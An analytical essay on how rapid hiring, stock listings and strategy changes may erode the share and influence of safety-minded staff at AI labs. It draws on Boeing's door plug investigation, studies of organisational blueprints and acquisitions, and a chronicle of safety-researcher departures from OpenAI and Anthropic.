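Anthropic's reputation also helps it recruit. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many of the company's thousands of recruits had joined because of one of its responsible practices (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*). He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, hoping those companies will copy the practice. This is some evidence that cautious people still seek Anthropic out, though new employees have good reason to tell the chief executive that they joined for the mission rather than the shares. If rivals copy Anthropic, the industry should become more careful,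 but cautious applicants will have less reason to prefer Anthropic.

That reputation is now in dispute within the AI safety community, which once supplied most of Anthropic's staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed. If young safety researchers come to share this view, fewer will apply, and recruiters with a thousand jobs to fill will have to hire more people from outside the safety community.

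Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that "we remain true to our vision" of AI systems that put safety and humans at the centre. Neither side offers much evidence. Five people is a small number compared with a workforce of more than 5,000, former employees may be unhappier than those who stayed, and a company can struggle to keep its culture and still succeed. The spokesperson described the company's intentions and did not address how growth had affected the staff.

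### The door plug

Boeing's recent history shows in unusual detail what can happen when a company loses experienced staff and then hires quickly. On 5 January 2024, six minutes after an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 took off from Portland, Oregon, a door plug blew out of its side at nearly 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. The four bolts that should have held it in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

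The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the missing bolts to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how workers found five faulty rivets beside the plug and had to open it to replace them. Boeing's rules required a removal record listing the steps for closing the plug and the inspections that had to follow, but nobody wrote one. Somebody opened the plug on 18 September 2023, and somebody closed it the next evening without the bolts. Other workers then covered it with insulation and a wall panel. Without a record, the inspector who signed off the area had no reason to think anyone had opened the plug.

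Only the 24 members of the door team were allowed to do this work. One of them, with about 25 years' experience, believed that nobody else was proficient with every type of door on the 737. On Sunday 17 September, a supervisor realised that nobody available could open the plug and decided to wait for the door team to return during the week. The team came in on Monday, but its expert was on leave that day and the next. The other four members the NTSB interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had opened a plug. The whole door team had gone home by the time somebody closed the plug.

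Boeing lost experienced workers in stages. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, it cut production, stopped hiring and did not replace people who left. The pandemic brought further cuts in 2020, and many of those who left were old enough to retire. To raise production again in 2022, Boeing hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. Output recovered from fewer than 10 aircraft a month to between 30 and 38. An executive told the NTSB that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over ten years from close to half to between 25% and 30%.

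New workers received some basic training and then learned their jobs from more experienced colleagues. Boeing had no list of the tasks they had to master, no way of grading them and no record of what they had learned. They mainly practised tasks that every aircraft needed, which did not include opening a plug. In the 20 months or so before the mistake, workers at Renton opened plugs on only six aircraft, so a recruit could work there for a year without seeing it done.

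By early 2023, experienced Boeing workers were reporting that new hires needed more training. Boeing had a procedure for deciding whether it could safely build aircraft faster, but it mainly covered limits on production, such as parts and the number of available workers. The NTSB found that Boeing never assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce, and so missed a chance to prevent mistakes. It also wrote that inexperienced people can meet safety standards if they have thorough training, clear instructions and effective oversight.

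Lack of experience may not have caused the accident. Nobody admitted to opening the plug, so the NTSB could not establish whether whoever opened it had enough training. All five door workers it interviewed had written removal records before. The instructions for these records were more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than positive guidance. Workers had been getting the records wrong for at least ten years, since long before the new recruits arrived. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that inexperience made an old and common mistake more likely and harder to catch.

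Sources disagree about whether Boeing workers were under pressure to hurry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that workers told investigators they felt pressed to work too fast and had to do jobs they weren't qualified for. In the NTSB's final report, several workers mention pressure, but most regard it as a normal part of meeting deadlines, and none describes pressure to do work beyond their abilities. The NTSB planned to survey Boeing's safety culture but decided that answers gathered after a seven-week strike would not reflect conditions in 2023. It therefore drew no conclusion about whether workers on the production line faced harmful pressure.

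After the accident, Boeing replaced the top managers at Renton and improved its training, according to Michigan Public (2025). New members of the door team now have to watch each task, do it with help, and then do it under supervision ten times. By June 2025, Boeing had only recently reached the rate of 38 aircraft a month that it had planned before the accident (Michigan Public, 2025).

### What carries over to a lab

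The Boeing case shows that fast hiring can make a company less safe by lowering its workers' competence, even if the recruits are as cautious as the existing staff. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the new workers cared less about passengers than the old ones did, so the case doesn't support the claim that fast hiring brings in people who care less about safety.

Software work also leaves better records than work on an aircraft door. Programmers' tools usually log who changed a file and when, and can block a change until a second person approves it. If someone at a lab with such tools made a software change comparable to opening the door plug, investigators would probably know within an hour who did it. But the log won't help much if the mistake was that nobody ran a safety test.

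Airlines had to ground their aircraft for inspection, whereas a lab can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers in minutes. However, it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A flaw in a popular model also reaches every user at once, while a door plug without bolts endangers only the people on one aircraft.

Boeing could say exactly what a properly closed door plug looks like, but nobody has an equally precise description of a safe AI model. A lab would therefore gain less from drilling recruits in a fixed procedure and would depend more on their judgement. Its veterans are also less experienced than Boeing's, because nobody has tested large language models for 25 years, and part of what a tester learned in 2023 is already out of date. A lab that replaces a veteran may therefore lose less technical knowledge than Boeing did.

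The closest parallel is with tasks that people rarely do. Most employees at a lab can learn to ship a model by watching their colleagues, because the lab does it often. Far fewer will see somebody stop a launch over a worrying test result. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had last stopped a launch this way in 2024, at least 82% of its staff in September 2026 would have joined too late to see it. They might believe that anyone can stop a launch and still not know whom to call, what evidence to bring, or how the company treated the last person who tried. A lab could rehearse stopping a launch, as Boeing now does with doors, by staging launches in which a test gives an alarming result.

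### More safety staff, and how much they can do

Growth can also bring in people who want to make AI safer. Joe Carlsmith, who led research on the risks of advanced AI at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A lab of 190 people might not have had such a job to offer. Hiring people like him seems inconsistent with a company losing its caution.

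Whether such hires address the worry about growth depends on their job. Suppose a lab had 60 safety staff out of 300 and now has 530 out of 5,300. It has almost nine times as many people to test its models, which is a gain if the number of models has grown more slowly. But safety staff have fallen from 20% of the workforce to 10%. The chance that a randomly chosen team of eight includes at least one of them has dropped from 83% to 57%, so teams will make many more everyday decisions without anyone who works on safety.

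The size of a safety team matters most when the team is very small. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small can't test a frontier model thoroughly, however much authority it has, and hiring ten more people would help a great deal.

Meta's case is more about authority. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products, as The Information reported. The move by itself hardly changed the number of safety specialists at Meta or their share of the staff, and it may even have helped them notice problems earlier. But a specialist on a product team may report to a manager with a launch date to meet, instead of one whose job is to raise objections.

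Employees at Anthropic have some formal authority as a group. Anthropic planned to issue them shares that carry votes on limited matters but no claim on profits. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. New employees would need the founders to agree. But if the founders wanted to overrule the trust, they would have to persuade a workforce that mostly joined after 2024.

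## What a change of strategy does to existing staff

The minority of Anthropic's staff who joined before 2025 now work for a very different company, as do OpenAI's earliest employees, who joined a nonprofit. Few of these people had any say in the change. Some will adapt, some will object and some will leave.

Early employees tend to hold the senior jobs, where it matters most if some kinds of people leave at higher rates than others. The size of the effect depends on how much more likely people are to leave when their employer becomes something they did not sign up for.

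### Love, work or money

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied this in about 100 young technology companies in Silicon Valley between 1991 and 1995. They asked a founder of each company whether there had been "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start. They then asked the current chief executive the same thing about the present. The answers differed on three points:

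| Part of the blueprint | Answers |
|---|---|
| Attachment: what keeps people at the company | love (a sense of belonging, as in a family), interesting work, or money |
| Selection: whom to hire | people with the skills for a particular task, people with long-term potential, or people who fit the company's values |
| Control: what keeps the work on course | colleagues and culture, professional standards, formal rules, or the boss in person |

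These answers can be combined in 36 ways, but most founders' answers matched or nearly matched one of five combinations. About a third of founders chose the "engineering" blueprint, which relies on interesting work, task skills and control by colleagues. Under the "star" blueprint, which resembles a university department, the company hires brilliant people for their potential, gives them interesting work and trusts their professional standards. In the "commitment" blueprint, people who share the company's values feel they belong to it and keep one another in line. The other two were bureaucracy and autocracy, and under autocracy the boss pays people to do as they are told. About 30% of founders had a mixture that fitted none of these.

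A blueprint in this sense is a leader's set of beliefs about employment. Those beliefs can differ from how the company actually treats its employees, and they are separate from its business strategy. A company could switch from selling chips to selling software with the same blueprint, or keep its product and start hiring a different kind of person.

Baron and colleagues measured change by counting the parts of the blueprint on which the founder and the current chief executive gave different answers, from none to three. The two agreed on every part in 44% of the companies.

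### From 7% to 21% a year

More people left the companies whose blueprints had changed. In the simplest version of the analysis, which covers 93 companies, the square root of yearly turnover rises in a straight line with the number of changes:

$$\sqrt{T} = 2.594 + 0.660\,d$$

Here $T$ is the percentage of employees who leave in a year and $d$ is the number of changed parts. With no changes, the right-hand side is 2.594, and squaring it gives a $T$ of about 6.7%. With three changes, it is 4.574, which gives 20.9%.

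| Parts of the blueprint that changed | Employees who leave in a year | Employees still there after four years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 76% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 64% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 51% |
| 3 | 20.9% | 39% |

The difference between no change and three changes is therefore about 14 percentage points a year. The paper puts it at only 3.92 points because it squares the increase alone (3 × 0.660 = 1.98, and 1.98² = 3.92). That would be right only if nobody ever left a company with a stable blueprint. The paper does the same in its other worked examples, so it understates its result.

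The table gives figures for a typical company. The average is nearly three points higher in every row because a few companies lost a great many people, but the gap between the rows stays the same.

The link hardly weakened when Baron and colleagues accounted for the company's size, age and funding, and for any change of chief executive. A new chief executive seemed at first to drive people out, but most of that effect disappeared once they accounted for the blueprint, which suggests that employees could cope with a new boss who kept the old terms.

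*Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, a 2006 follow-up by Hannan, Baron and colleagues, tracked the Stanford companies until 2001 and found a similar contrast. Companies that changed their blueprint were more likely to fail, while those that hired a chief executive from outside were not appreciably more likely to do so. Both kinds of change slowed the growth of a company's market value after it went public.

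### Who left

A change of blueprint could drive out long-serving employees because it breaks the company's unwritten agreement with them. Or it could drive out new recruits who expected the company they had heard about and found a different one.

Baron and colleagues had no records of individual departures, so they looked at how long the remaining employees had been there. For each part of the blueprint that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 points higher. Both comparisons allow for the company's recent turnover. The figures suggest that long-serving employees were leaving, because turnover among disappointed recruits could also produce many newcomers but would leave the long-serving group intact. The evidence is indirect, and Baron and colleagues call it exploratory.

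The bigger weakness is that the interviews showed whether a blueprint had changed but not when, so some of the departures may have come first. A company that kept losing people might well have changed its blueprint to keep them. Baron and colleagues doubt this because their interviewees often described a change of culture as divisive but never as a response to high turnover. Some of the changes associated with the most departures, such as a move to autocracy, would also be a strange way to persuade engineers to stay. The link also held when they accounted for crises, such as large losses or layoffs, that could explain both the new blueprint and the departures. It is still a correlation, in a sample where the median company had about 40 employees.

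The kind of change mattered too. Companies that abandoned the star or commitment blueprint seem to have suffered most, while those that left bureaucracy lost fewer people than before. But some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. Only one company in the turnover data went from star to bureaucracy, and only one from bureaucracy to engineering.

Turnover was also higher the longer a company had had venture capital, and this link weakened once the analysis included the current chief executive's blueprint. Baron and colleagues suggest that venture capitalists push young companies to adopt formal management and replace some early employees. This is the closest the study comes to tracing how funding changes a company and how that change leads to the loss of early staff, but the link between venture capital and turnover was only just statistically significant.

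### Inventors after a stock market listing

In the Stanford data, turnover was lower at companies that had been listed for longer. That seems only weakly reassuring for Anthropic, because the listed companies had typically been public for only about two years, and many of their employees were probably still waiting for stock options to vest. In some versions of the analysis, turnover rose soon after a listing and fell later. One founder worried in an interview about what would motivate people once they could sell their shares.

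The effects of going public are also hard to study because companies choose when to list. Many do so just after a breakthrough, so their research would probably look less impressive a few years later even if they had stayed private. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) addresses this by comparing companies that listed with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. The sample included nearly 2,000 companies that applied between 1985 and 2003, according to a summary for Stanford's business school (Andrews, 2013).

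Withdrawing is a choice too, and a company might do it because its research was going badly. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ, the American stock exchange where many technology companies list, in the two months after each application. More companies withdrew when the market fell, so two similar companies that applied in the same year could end up with different owners because one had applied just before a bad month. Market movements after a company had decided did not predict the quality of its later research. They would have if the market were affecting research in some other way.

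Companies that listed produced as many patents as before, but the patents were about 40% less novel, judging by how often later patents cited them. Bernstein's 2011 working paper of the same title also follows the inventors. Inventors at companies that listed were about 18% more likely to leave over the next five years, and those who stayed produced patents of 48% lower quality. The companies also hired many new inventors, whose patents were better than those of the inventors who stayed but worse than those of the inventors who left.

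At companies that listed, the inventors who left had produced more-cited patents before the listing than those who stayed. At companies that withdrew their plans to list, the better inventors tended to stay. The working paper can follow only inventors who later patented something elsewhere, so it misses anyone who retired early on the proceeds of a listing.

These results separate the effect of losing people from the effect on those who remain. The 48% fall accounts for the quality of each inventor's earlier patents, so the departure of the best people cannot explain it directly, although losing those colleagues may have hurt the work of those who stayed. Going public seems to have greatly changed the work of the people who stayed, as well as changing who worked there. If caution responds in the same way as inventiveness, a lab could keep nearly all its careful employees and still get much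 less care from them.

That condition may well not hold. A highly cited patent may come from a reckless project, and a company that turns to conventional projects may be taking fewer risks. The research on scrutiny found that listed companies have fewer injuries than private ones. In an AI lab, the closest match to Bernstein's novel patents is probably long-term safety research, which may take years to produce anything and is hard to explain to a shareholder. Testing a model before its release is closer to routine work, and a listing might affect it quite differently.

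One explanation for the departures is that a listing makes inventors rich and leaves them a smaller stake in whatever they invent next. Another is that managers begin to avoid projects that investors won't understand, and ambitious people lose interest. Bernstein finds some support for the second explanation. At companies where the chief executive also chaired the board, and so had more protection from shareholders, novelty fell less and inventors were less likely to leave. Anthropic's managers have even stronger protection, but its employees' new wealth is also unusually large.

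### Employees who never chose their new employer

People usually consider what a company is like before they take a job there, but they don't get that chance if the company changes after they join. Studies of takeovers give some idea of how much this matters.

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used American census records to follow 230,000 employees of 3,700 technology start-ups that larger companies had bought. Kim compared them with people of similar age, sex and earnings whom the same buyers had hired directly in the same year. Within a year, 34% of the acquired employees had left, against 12% of the direct hires. The gap narrowed after that, which suggests that people decide fairly quickly whether they can accept the new arrangement. A lab that sees few departures two years after a change of direction may already have lost the people who objected.

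Kim also measured the mismatch between each start-up and its buyer, counting a company as entrepreneurial if people who left it tended to join young companies. Employees of an entrepreneurial start-up were especially likely to leave if the buyer was less entrepreneurial. Ordinary recruits who made the same kind of move weren't especially likely to leave, presumably because they had known what to expect. The best-paid start-up employees left fastest, probably because they had other offers.

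The census records do not show whether people resigned or the buyer dismissed them. Kim excluded those who never worked for the buyer or did so only briefly, and found that those who left later were not noticeably more likely to become unemployed than other leavers. Even so, some of the 34% were probably dismissed.

The published version of *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) reports that the gap was smaller for employees who had been at the start-up longer. This is hard to reconcile with the old guard's departures in the Stanford study. But the gap was also smaller where the founders stayed and where the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. Long-serving employees may put up with a new owner as long as their own part of the company keeps its people and habits. A change in how they work seems to drive them out, which fits the Stanford finding about new chief executives.

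Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them at a profit a few years later, bring financial pressure more directly. *Physician Turnover Increased In Private Equity–Acquired Physician Practices* (Singh, Bejarano Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 American eye practices that such firms had bought with 403 that they had not. The share of eye doctors leaving each year rose from 4.9% before the purchases to 22.2% afterwards at the acquired practices, and from 7.7% to 8.8% at the others. After adjustments, the purchases raised turnover by about 13 percentage points.

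Within three years, the practices also had 47% more clinicians than they would otherwise have had. More than two doctors under 40 arrived for each one who left, but more doctors over 60 left than arrived. An outsider who only counted doctors would have seen the growth and missed that the people who had built the practices were leaving.

Retirement could explain part of this, since selling the practice is a natural last step in an eye doctor's career. Singh and colleagues do not know why anyone left, and some doctors may only have moved to another office of the same owner. The result for eye practices may also be unusually high. Fierce Healthcare describes a similar study of 451 primary care practices, where departures rose by 28% after a purchase, compared with more than tripling at the eye practices. The trade publication says this may be because family doctors have long relationships with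 their patients and find it harder to leave.

These gaps are far larger than the differences in departure rates that personality produces. Take the hypothetical lab from earlier, where 60% of staff and 20% of recruits are cautious. Suppose a change of strategy affects its cautious employees as a takeover affected the people in Kim's study, so that 34% of them leave in a year, compared with 12% of the others. If the lab stays the same size, the cautious share falls to 45%, compared with 55% if everyone had left at the lower rate. If the lab doubles in size, the share falls to 32% instead of 38%. So even a shock of this size reduces the cautious share of a fast-growing lab less than hiring does.

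The assumption behind this example is probably too pessimistic. In the example, every cautious employee dislikes the new strategy and everyone else is indifferent to it.

### People who disagree and stay

Some people who no longer fit in leave, and others stay. Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald (2018) followed about 40,000 professionals in American private equity for ten years, using political donations to estimate how far each person's politics differed from the rest of the firm's (Texas McCombs, *Political Misfits in the Workplace*). Conservatives in liberal firms were more likely than average to leave, while liberals in conservative firms were less likely to.

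Both groups described similar discomfort and isolation to interviewers, according to Bermiss's summary for the LSE. But some of the liberals saw their position as an opportunity. One said there was "no better place to proselytise than in a place full of nonbelievers". Others resembled what researchers call tempered radicals, who disagree with their employer but stay and press for small improvements, as an environmentalist at an oil company might.

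Many cautious people at AI labs give this kind of reason for being there, so they may be more like the liberals in this study than the conservatives. If so, a lab's drift away from their views could make some of them more determined to stay. Those who keep objecting help protect its safety norms, even if they win only one argument in ten, but those who stop because colleagues roll their eyes only add to the number of cautious staff.

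Most of the evidence on disagreement with leaders, as opposed to colleagues, suggests that employees who disagree are more likely to leave. *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (2019) found that employees were more likely to leave when their political donations did not match the chief executive's preferences. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) examined the careers of millions of American federal employees between 1988 and 2011, and found that senior career officials left at a higher rate after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose views differed from the new president's. This is fairly similar to a change of strategy at a lab, because the organisation and the job title stay the same while the purpose of the work changes. Officials also lose influence when a president distrusts their agency, which alone might make an ambitious person leave.

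### The labs' blueprints

Applying the Stanford scheme to OpenAI and Anthropic is a matter of interpretation. It means relying on public accounts of how the labs treat their staff, whereas Baron and colleagues interviewed the leaders about their beliefs. With that warning, a plausible classification looks like this:

| | Attachment | Selection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Anthropic | love | fit | colleagues and culture |
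| Anthropic in late 2026 | love or work | fit, with more weight on skills and potential | culture, with more formal rules |
| Early OpenAI | work | potential | professional standards |
| OpenAI in late 2026 | work, with more weight on money | skills | uncertain, perhaps formal rules |

Early Anthropic, which recruited mostly from the AI safety community, comes close to the commitment blueprint. Selection has changed most clearly since then, because that community cannot supply thousands of people. Control has changed less, as Amodei still relies on talks to the whole staff to maintain a shared culture.

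OpenAI began as a research nonprofit that recruited well-known scientists, which suggests the star blueprint. It tripled its staff in about a year, which is hard to do without hiring for skills it needs immediately. The evidence on control is weaker. OpenAI fired three people for allegedly mishandling information, which shows that it enforces some formal rules, but an organisation can do that and still let its researchers direct their own work.

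On this reading, Anthropic has changed one part of its blueprint and OpenAI has changed one or two. The Stanford equation would give yearly turnover of about 11% for Anthropic and 11% to 15% for OpenAI. These figures aren't reliable forecasts, because the equation is based on companies a hundredth of the size in a different decade.

Anthropic's row leaves out money, even though the average employee's stake was worth $44 million, because it follows the rule used in the Stanford study. Nearly all the leaders in that study thought pay mattered for keeping staff, but Baron and colleagues recorded money as the basis of attachment only if a leader put it first, and recorded work if the answer was unclear. Neither lab's leaders describe employment simply as an exchange of labour for money. An employee who sees a colleague stay on for one more vesting date might classify the lab differently.

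A founder still runs each lab. In the Stanford companies, a change of blueprint seems to have caused somewhat more departures when the first chief executive stayed in charge, though this result was just short of statistically significant. Baron and colleagues suggest that a founder who stays on constantly reminds employees of what the company used to be. A new chief executive from outside can also change the terms without breaking any promises of their own.

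The Stanford study's scheme also omits the attachment that matters most here, the belief that the company serves a goal the employee cares about. In the study, "love" means loyalty to the company and "work" means enjoyment of the problem. Someone who joined a lab out of fear of what AI might do may feel neither. They lose their reason to stay if they stop believing the lab is a good way to reduce that danger, even if the hiring, the management and the feeling of belonging haven't changed.

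## Departures of cautious staff from AI labs

A cautious employee who no longer trusts a lab can resign, or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about organisations in decline. His argument explains how a few resignations could do disproportionate damage, and why the threat of resigning can make a company more careful.

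### When leaving weakens the critics

Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight. The customers who most needed reliable delivery switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people who would have complained hardest if they had had no choice. Because the government covered the railways' losses, the managers barely felt the missing business.

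If an AI lab skipped a safety test, the employees most concerned about it would be the first to leave. Fewer people would then object to the next skipped test, which would give the most cautious of the remaining staff another reason to leave.

The founding of Anthropic may have made OpenAI less careful, because worried OpenAI researchers could now move to a rival that seemed to share their concerns instead of staying to argue for caution. Anthropic's own staff have no obviously more cautious frontier lab to join. They have more reason to argue from inside, since leaving would mean giving up frontier work.

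Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the organisation knows the person might leave and would miss them. Suppose an employee asks for a delay that would cost the lab $D$, and that losing the employee would cost it $L$. The chance that the employee leaves is $r$ if the manager refuses and $c$ if the manager agrees. A manager who cares only about money will agree when

$$(r-c)L > D$$

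Suppose the delay costs \$20 million and losing a leading researcher costs \$50 million (both figures are invented). If the researcher has a 60% chance of leaving after a refusal and a 10% chance otherwise, the left side comes to \$25 million, which is more than the delay costs, so the manager agrees. A researcher who would never leave has no such leverage, and neither does one who has already decided to go, because $r$ and $c$ are equal in both cases. An engineer whose loss would cost only \$500,000 would need about 80 colleagues to make the same threat.

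A researcher who resigns from an AI lab still has to live with whatever its models do. Hirschman thought that people in this position might stay too long, because the worse the organisation became, the more they would feel it needed them. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs. Few resignations may therefore mean that a lab is careful, or that it has many critics who stay because they think things would get worse without them.

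### OpenAI's early losses

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, and 10News reports that they cited concerns about governance. OpenAI had announced in December 2020 that the founders were planning a project focused less on products and more on research, and said it supported the move.

More safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, quit in April. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, resigned in May. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then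 dissolved the team.

OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power. The newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got that much. If that is right, scarce resources affected safety research directly before they affected staffing. OpenAI used the computing power for other things, and people who wanted it for safety research then left.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. AGI here means AI that can do most valuable human work. The estimate implies far more departures than ordinary turnover would produce in a few months. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record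 of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

The estimate came from Kokotajlo, a former employee, who had to decide who counted as an AGI safety researcher. He could not speak for everyone's reasons, and said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left for Anthropic, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research, and that a lack of support for alignment work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. His account doesn't fit Kokotajlo's explanation very well, though people leaving a company also have reasons to avoid criticizing it.

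Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October after more than six years. According to Obsolete, he cited limits on what he could publish and warned that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI moved his team's work to other departments. Lilian Weng, who led OpenAI's safety systems work, left in November and later joined Thinking Machines Lab.

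Counts of departures miss some of the most important staffing changes, because safety leaders can give up their roles without leaving the lab. OpenAI's Preparedness team, created in December 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from the company's models, lost two heads in nine months, though neither left the company at the time. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 to become an intern on a team working on healthcare. OpenAI said it had reorganised its safety work under a committee, and that Candela would probably stay involved in some way.

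### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, anyone leaving OpenAI also had a strong financial reason not to say why. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested, and the agreement barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

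After the report, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. The company dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

A non-disparagement clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it. Somebody with \$2 million in vested shares and a mild objection to the company's testing would probably have signed and said nothing, while somebody who thought OpenAI might help cause a catastrophe might have refused. The public complaints from before May 2024 would then come mostly from people with unusually strong views, and leave out a larger group with milder worries. Comparing the number of complaints before and after the change would also be misleading, since complaints could have risen only because making them no longer put people's shares at risk.

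### February to August 2026

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", a warning that also covered dangers well beyond AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not give a specific reason for leaving. The letter is evidence of unease at a company trying to be careful, but it does not identify any careless decision.

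Two days later, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, was much more specific in an essay for the New York Times, objecting to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and to the chatbot's potential for manipulating users. OpenAI had said in January that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Of all the resignations, this one is the most directly connected to financial pressure, because Hitzig objected to a way of making money. It has much less to do with catastrophic risk.

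Two of xAI's co-founders quit in the same week. Entrepreneur presents their departures as part of the tension over safety but reports no safety objection from either. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) acknowledges that the people who left that week gave different reasons, then describes them as safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. Reporters who have come to expect safety resignations can easily give other departures the same label.

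Some people left OpenAI that winter because they wanted to do different research. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, who said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Competition from Google and Anthropic made long-term research harder to justify, and some of the people who did it left. Their departures resemble the loss of inventors at newly listed companies. They were not necessarily more cautious than their colleagues.

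OpenAI also broke up its Mission Alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says that the company moved all seven employees to other teams. The leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change routine, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. The transfers did not change the share of cautious staff at the company, but they may have reduced those employees' influence.

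Achiam resigned in July after nearly nine years. According to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, he did not attribute the decision to any single incident and planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the committee overseeing safety decisions, also left that month.

A few days after Achiam resigned, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving the post. OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, and it made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work would now have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argue that a safety team inside research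 will find it harder to delay a product.

When a lab moves safety researchers into a product group, as Meta did with its Responsible AI staff, they may notice problems sooner but find it harder to object.

Heidecke's reasons for leaving are unknown. Gizmodo remarks on how quickly OpenAI's safety chiefs leave, but says there is no direct evidence that this departure was a way of cutting safety procedures. It quotes Chen as saying that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. This suggests the job had become harder, which might be reason enough to leave.

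According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team as well at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that both sides agree that separate leaders handle biological risk, cyberattacks and other subjects, but disagree on whether that still amounts to a team. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had come from Anthropic only in February and moved to a narrower job inside OpenAI.

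Many executives with no safety duties left OpenAI around the same time, including its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped down for health reasons. Business Insider counted twelve executive departures in 2026 by mid-August. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) links the changes to OpenAI's plans to go public. The summer's safety departures may therefore have had little to do with safety. They would still matter, because a company that replaces its leaders to please investors can lose cautious ones too, even if none of them objected to anything.

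### A resignation and three dismissals

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that can improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they must build such AI first because nobody else would be as responsible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he was leaving the industry.

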